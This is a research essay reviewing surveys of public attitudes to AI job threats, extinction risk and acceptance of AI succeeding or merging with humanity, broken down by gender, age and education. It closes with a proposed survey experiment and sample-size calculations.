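People can also see a greater threat to their own jobs without seeing a greater threat to society. Jacobs measured the threat people saw to their own job and industry separately from the threat they saw to the economy, politics and the country. Workers who valued their job mainly for its status saw a relatively high threat to themselves and a relatively low one to society. In India, people who used AI at work rated the threat to their own job 0.28 standard deviations higher, but the threat to society 0.17 standard deviations lower.

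None of these results is about extinction. The closest evidence is *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, which measured fear of losing jobs to AI and fear of a machine revolt in the same 1,151 people. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, put the two fears in separate groups. The correlations between the study's nine factors ranged from about 0.15 to 0.61. Squaring those figures shows that job anxiety could account for between 2% and 37% of the variation in fear of a revolt. Researchers at a Turkish university recruited the volunteers in 2024 through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so the result may not hold for a national population. Someone can also fear that machines will dominate people without expecting them to kill everyone.

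Comparisons between groups give little sign that worrying about jobs leads people to worry about extinction. Employed women worry about their jobs more than employed men do, but Rethink Priorities reported no gender gap on extinction risk in 2023. British graduates worry about their jobs more than non-graduates do, but graduates in YouGov's April 2026 US poll were, if anything, less concerned about extinction than non-graduates. These surveys come from different years and countries, and the two worries could be linked within each group even if the group averages do not show it.

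## Do the gaps extend to accepting that AI replaces humanity?

No published survey seems to have asked people whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity and reported the answers by sex, age or education. Polls on worry about AI are a poor guide to acceptance of replacement, because people can be unworried for different reasons. Even if women worry more about AI than men do, it doesn't follow that men are more willing to see humanity replaced.

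How much someone worries about AI replacing humanity depends on how likely and how bad they think it is. Someone who thinks it likely and bad will probably worry. Someone who thinks it bad but practically impossible will not, and neither will someone who thinks it likely but acceptable, so a poll that asks only about worry would record the same answer for both.

Many voters in Jain's poll thought extinction by AI likely but gave the issue low priority, which doesn't mean they accept extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. On average, they ranked preventing extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, yet two-thirds of them said extinction would be bad.

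People also judge the risk of AI in general separately from whether creating it is wrong. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. About 49% gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society, but only 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, so at least 22% saw a high risk without agreeing that it is wrong. Women were more likely than men to see a high risk (51% against 45%), and people aged 18 to 25 were more likely to than over-65s (57% against 44%). The report gives the moral answers only for the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether these groups differ on them.

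### What "replacement" can mean

A few people favour replacement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls them "AI successionists" and describes how their views vary. Some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but would be open to a future in which digital species succeed humanity. A survey respondent who hears the word "replace" might imagine that future, a massacre or something else, so a useful survey would have to separate at least four cases.

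| Case | What happens to people | What comes after them |
|---|---|---|
| Violent extinction | AI kills everyone | AI, with or without consciousness |
| Succession by conscious AI | Over several generations, people freely choose to have no more children | AI systems that have feelings and experiences |
| Succession by non-conscious AI | The same | AI systems that act intelligently but experience nothing |
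| Merging | People gradually replace parts of their bodies and brains with machines, or upload their minds to computers | The same people in another form, or copies of them |

The same person may accept some forms of succession and reject others. The forum post *Why I Am Not a Successionist* rejects killing or sterilising family members so that smarter, kinder people can take their place. But it accepts very gradual human improvement, provided that each generation endorses the next and nobody is "replaced" at any particular moment. If a poll asked whether humanity may give way to something better, either yes or no would misrepresent this view.

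Merging is especially confusing because it may involve no loss of life. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* discusses an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether the human race should endure. Thiel then talked about uploading minds to computers, which the article distinguishes from creating a successor species. Someone who hopes to live on as software may welcome a future without biological humans but be horrified by one in which somebody else's machines are in control.

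Consciousness matters because a world of machines that experience nothing contains nobody who could enjoy it. However, even when a pollster says that the AI successors are conscious, many respondents may not believe it and may reject them as lifeless machines. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) cites a study by Ladak and Caviola in which 44% of participants believed that AI can never have feelings, 31% were uncertain and 25% thought it possible. Many of the doubters pointed to the lack of a biological body.

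### The polls that come closest

*AI Principles* (February 2026), a Future of Life Institute poll, asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two statements, one of which begins, "AI should serve people, not replace them." Eighty percent chose that statement, 10 percent chose the other and 10 percent were not sure. The published results don't split these answers by sex, age or education.

Even with a breakdown, the question would not measure acceptance of replacement. The first statement also calls for privacy rights, protection of children, limits on concentrated power and accountability for companies. The alternative is about fast progress and light regulation, and doesn't mention replacing anyone. A voter who dislikes regulation but would be appalled by human extinction could easily choose it. Another might choose the first statement because of its privacy rights and still accept humanity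 handing over to AI in a thousand years.

Two narrower statements in the poll come a little closer to this question. 72% agreed that AI must not irreversibly reduce humanity's agency over its future, and 7% disagreed. 70% agreed that AI must not have legal personhood or a design that would make it deserve personhood, and 13% disagreed. The second statement would rule out building conscious successors, but people may disagree with it out of concern for the AI systems rather than a wish for them to replace humanity. The poll is also small for measuring gender gaps in uncommon answers. Its margin of error of 4.7 points implies a design effect of about 2.3, so for an answer given by a tenth of voters, the margin of error on the gender gap would be between 5 and 6 points.

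*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey published by the Future of Life Institute, does describe who wants to press ahead. In it, 2,000 US adults read a description of "superhuman AI" and said how companies should develop it. Of the 16% who wanted development to continue as normal business or as fast as possible, 66% were men and 39% were aged 18 to 34. If men make up 49% of adults, about 22% of men and 11% of women were in this group, a gap of 11 ± 4 points at a design effect of 1.7. If people aged 18 to 34 make up 29% of adults, about 22% of them were in the group, compared with 14% of older adults. Graduates were only slightly overrepresented.

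Wanting fast development doesn't imply acceptance of replacement, since many of these people may expect AI to remain a tool. The survey also asked whether "potential extinction of humanity" was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad one. These respondents may not be indifferent to extinction, since between 22% and 24% also called each of the other five risks a bad reason, including a concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. They may reject any argument for holding back, think the risks are far-fetched, or have misunderstood the confusing phrase "good reason not to develop".

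The clearest gender gap on a related question is in support for letting AI govern. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a poll of 1,496 likely voters under 40, sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. In the poll, 46% of men and 37% of women supported giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions, a gap of 9 ± 6 points if half the respondents were women. Support for giving AI control of the world's largest militaries was 40% among those aged 18 to 24 and 30% among those aged 35 to 39. The poll left out people 40 and older, so it can't be used to compare the young with the old.

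The wording encouraged support. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025), the question on policy first stated that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, and the question on militaries gave the purpose as reducing deaths in war. Careless answers may also have raised support, because two of the five answers were in favour, so a person clicking at random would support each proposal 40% of the time. Voters who want AI to run the government also presumably expect humanity to survive, so the poll is evidence that young men are more willing than young women to hand over authority to AI, but not that they are more willing to accept human extinction.

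### How bad people think extinction would be

Coleman's team came closer to the moral question by asking, "Would it be good or bad if humanity went extinct" in the next 100 years. They explained that extinction meant no human being would ever live again.

| Sample | People | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 185 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| China, 2023 | 143 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
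| United States, 2024 | 251 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

A separate question covered likelihood, and the median American answer was 5%. The same survey can therefore measure both what people expect and what they think of it, and respondents seem to distinguish the two easily.

The share of these people who would accept extinction is uncertain. Only about 7% of Americans in the two samples called it good, but the share could be about a third if those who answered "neither good nor bad" also consider it permissible. None of the participants had read about a successor to humanity. Most assumed a catastrophe that involved great suffering, and participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one. An orderly handover to AI might therefore be more acceptable to them, or less if they find the idea of being replaced by machines repulsive.

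The article gives no results by sex, age or education. The team has published its data, so anyone could easily check for gaps, but the samples are too small to detect any but a large one. In the 2024 sample, about 17 people called extinction good, and the margin of error on a gender gap would be about 6 percentage points. Combining the two American samples would reduce it to just under 5 points.

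The details of a scenario can change people's answers a great deal. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% said bad. They then asked larger samples in Britain and the United States to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did were then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. People who chose the second considered extinction uniquely bad, far worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover.

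The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the scenario. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors would have had a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

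Of the extinction scenarios, sterilisation is the most like peaceful succession because nobody dies early, although nobody chooses it. With fewer deaths to think about, more of the British participants focused on the loss of humanity's future. The American result was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. People therefore still object to extinction when it isn't violent, and some notice the lost future more.

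No version in the main experiments tests whether people would judge extinction differently if a better successor replaced humanity. In the last version, extinction also meant that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". AI successors could preserve both, and could perhaps enjoy the wonderful future themselves. People who mainly regret the loss of happiness or knowledge should then mind extinction less, while those who want *humans* to have that future should mind it just as much. The experiments don't show how many people hold each view.

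The main article reports no results by sex, and comparing the two countries doesn't show whether men and women differed. Women made up 35% of the British sample and 49% of the American one, but that can't account for the full 18-point difference between the countries in the sterilisation version. Even if every man and no woman had found extinction uniquely bad, the different shares of women would have produced a difference of only 13 or 14 points.

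### Uploading, implants and digital minds

Research on mind uploading is relevant to whether people would accept merging with AI. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo and colleagues gave 952 people stories about a scientist who transfers a mind to a computer. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared strongly about purity condemned the upload more, while science fiction fans approved of it more. Women tend to score higher than men on sexual disgust, which is a reason to expect a gender gap in views of uploading. People who were more anxious about death also approved more, perhaps because they see uploading as a way to survive. If so, their approval is weak evidence about whether they would give up their place to a different being.

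Questions about brain implants have the same problem. In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Thirteen percent thought widespread use would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and the rest were not sure. Because a person with an implant is still a person, even a large gender gap on this question would be weak evidence about whether men and women differ in accepting that AI replaces humanity, though it might help predict answers about the early stages of merging with AI.

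Caring about digital minds is also different from wanting them to replace humanity. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports US surveys from 2021 and 2023 by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. In 2023, 71% of people agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 69% supported a ban on developing it. Many people must have held both views, so believing that an AI system would matter morally doesn't make people want to create it.

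*World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* uses 2,401 answers from the same project and includes age among its possible predictors. It covers what people expect to happen in a world where sentient AI is common, such as cruelty to AI, exploitation of its labour and campaigns for its rights. These are forecasts of how humans will behave, so an age difference in them wouldn't show that younger or older people find replacement more acceptable.

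An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is more useful as a model for future research. Participants imagined working for a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. The researchers randomly told some of them that the project had safeguards, told others that it had none, and gave a third group no information about safeguards. Among the 768 members of the public, 48% supported the project with safeguards, 42% supported it with no information and 21% supported it without safeguards. Safeguards evidently matter to people in this case, and the conditions under which AI would replace humanity might matter as much. But the project didn't threaten to replace anyone, and the published results compare the public with AI researchers rather than men with women.

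### Would the explanations for worry also apply to acceptance?

If women worry more because they are more sensitive to risk, they may also be less willing to accept AI replacing humanity. Handing the world to AI would be irreversible, and nobody can be sure that the successors would be conscious or kind, so a risk-averse person has good reason to refuse. That reason disappears if a good outcome is certain. In Magistro's experiment on jobs, the gender gap vanished when the gains were guaranteed. If acceptance of replacement works the same way, surveys should find little or no gender gap when they present happy, conscious successors as a fact, and a larger gap when they present them as a possibility. Risk aversion could even favour succession, since a cautious person might prefer a peaceful handover to a gamble with even odds of a glorious human future or a violent end.

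The argument from familiarity is that people who talk to chatbots every day may come to see them as minds, and so as possible successors to humanity. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* describes it as very plausible that attitudes will shift as people interact with more human-like systems. If familiarity has this effect, young people should be more accepting of AI replacing humanity, because they use chatbots far more than old people do. There should be almost no gender gap, since men and women are now about equally likely to use them.

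People who know more about AI may, however, be less willing to accept it replacing humanity. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of those with high scores, 79% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. Part of this gap may reflect careless or undecided respondents among the low scorers, since they were also less likely to call ending scarcity a good reason to develop superhuman AI (54% against 71%). But among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. Whether people familiar with AI appear more or less accepting may thus depend on how the survey measures familiarity.

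Exposure at work is the least promising explanation for a gender gap in acceptance. A bookkeeper who has watched software take over the accounts may well resent the idea of AI replacing people in general, but losing a job hurts because of the lost income and status, and a succession that took several generations would threaten neither for anyone working today. Any effect would also be tiny. Suppose that 7% of people accept replacement and that nobody in the most exposed jobs does. Women in high-income countries are 6 percentage points more likely than men to have such jobs, so exposure would lower women's acceptance by only about 0.4 points more than men's (0.06 × 7). For the same reason, exposure could hardly explain an age gap, except perhaps between workers who fear for their future and retired people.

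None of the three explanations covers values directly. A person may oppose replacement because they love their grandchildren, believe that God made humans for a purpose or think that a species has a right to continue. Another may accept it because they care only about the total amount of happiness, whoever feels it. If men and women, or young and old people, differ in these values, they could differ in how much they accept replacement even if they are equally worried about AI.

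### A study that would decide it

A survey experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning each respondent to one of the four cases: violent extinction, succession by conscious AI, succession by non-conscious AI, or merging. The researchers would then compare men with women, and people of different ages and education levels, within each case.

After reading the case, each respondent would answer three questions in random order:

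- How likely is this to happen in the next 100 years, from 0% to 100%?
- How worried are you about it?
- If it did happen, would it be morally acceptable or unacceptable?

The third question needs a "not sure" option and a follow-up on whether the outcome would be good, bad or neither, because people can tolerate something without welcoming it. Similarly, in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts rated statements about the next ten years, including "AI destroys humanity", on separate scales for risk, benefit and value.

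The necessary sample depends on how rare acceptance is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of men and 5% of women accept a given case. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the expected size. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.10 − 0.05)² = 431

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. This assumes a simple random sample. With a design effect of 1.85, as in the AI Policy Institute's poll, it rises to about 800 men and 800 women. All four cases together would need about 6,400 people.

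Showing that the gap differs between cases would take more respondents. If the gap were 5 points for succession by non-conscious AI, while 7.5% of both men and women accepted merging, the same calculation gives about 1,600 men and 1,600 women in each case. Testing the prediction about certain and uncertain successors would need similar numbers and an extra version of the scenario.

Comparing age or education groups as precisely as men and women would require more respondents. If a fifth of adults are under 30, a case with 1,600 respondents would include about 800 men and 800 women but only about 320 under-30s. To compare under-30s with over-65s, the researchers would have to recruit extra people from both groups until each had about 800 per case. The shortfall would be smaller for education because graduates make up more of the population.

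Disbelief that AI can be conscious would make some effects look smaller. Suppose describing an AI as conscious raises acceptance from 5% to 15% among people who think AI could be conscious, but has no effect on the 44% who think AI can never have feelings. Overall acceptance would then rise to only about 11% (5 + 0.56 × 10). The researchers should ask about this belief before describing the case, then report results with and without the doubters. The main comparison should include them, because if more women than men were doubters, dropping them would change who is being compared.

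Careless answers are an even greater threat, because so few people are likely to accept replacement. If 12% of under-30s and 3% of over-65s clicked at random between "acceptable", "unacceptable" and "not sure", random clicking alone would produce acceptance of 4% among the young and 1% among the old. Young people would then appear four times as willing to see humanity replaced, even though nobody in either group had seriously said so. A probability panel would reduce the risk. The questionnaire should also include an item with a known answer, such as Pew's question about being licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and report each group's share of false answers alongside its share who accept replacement.
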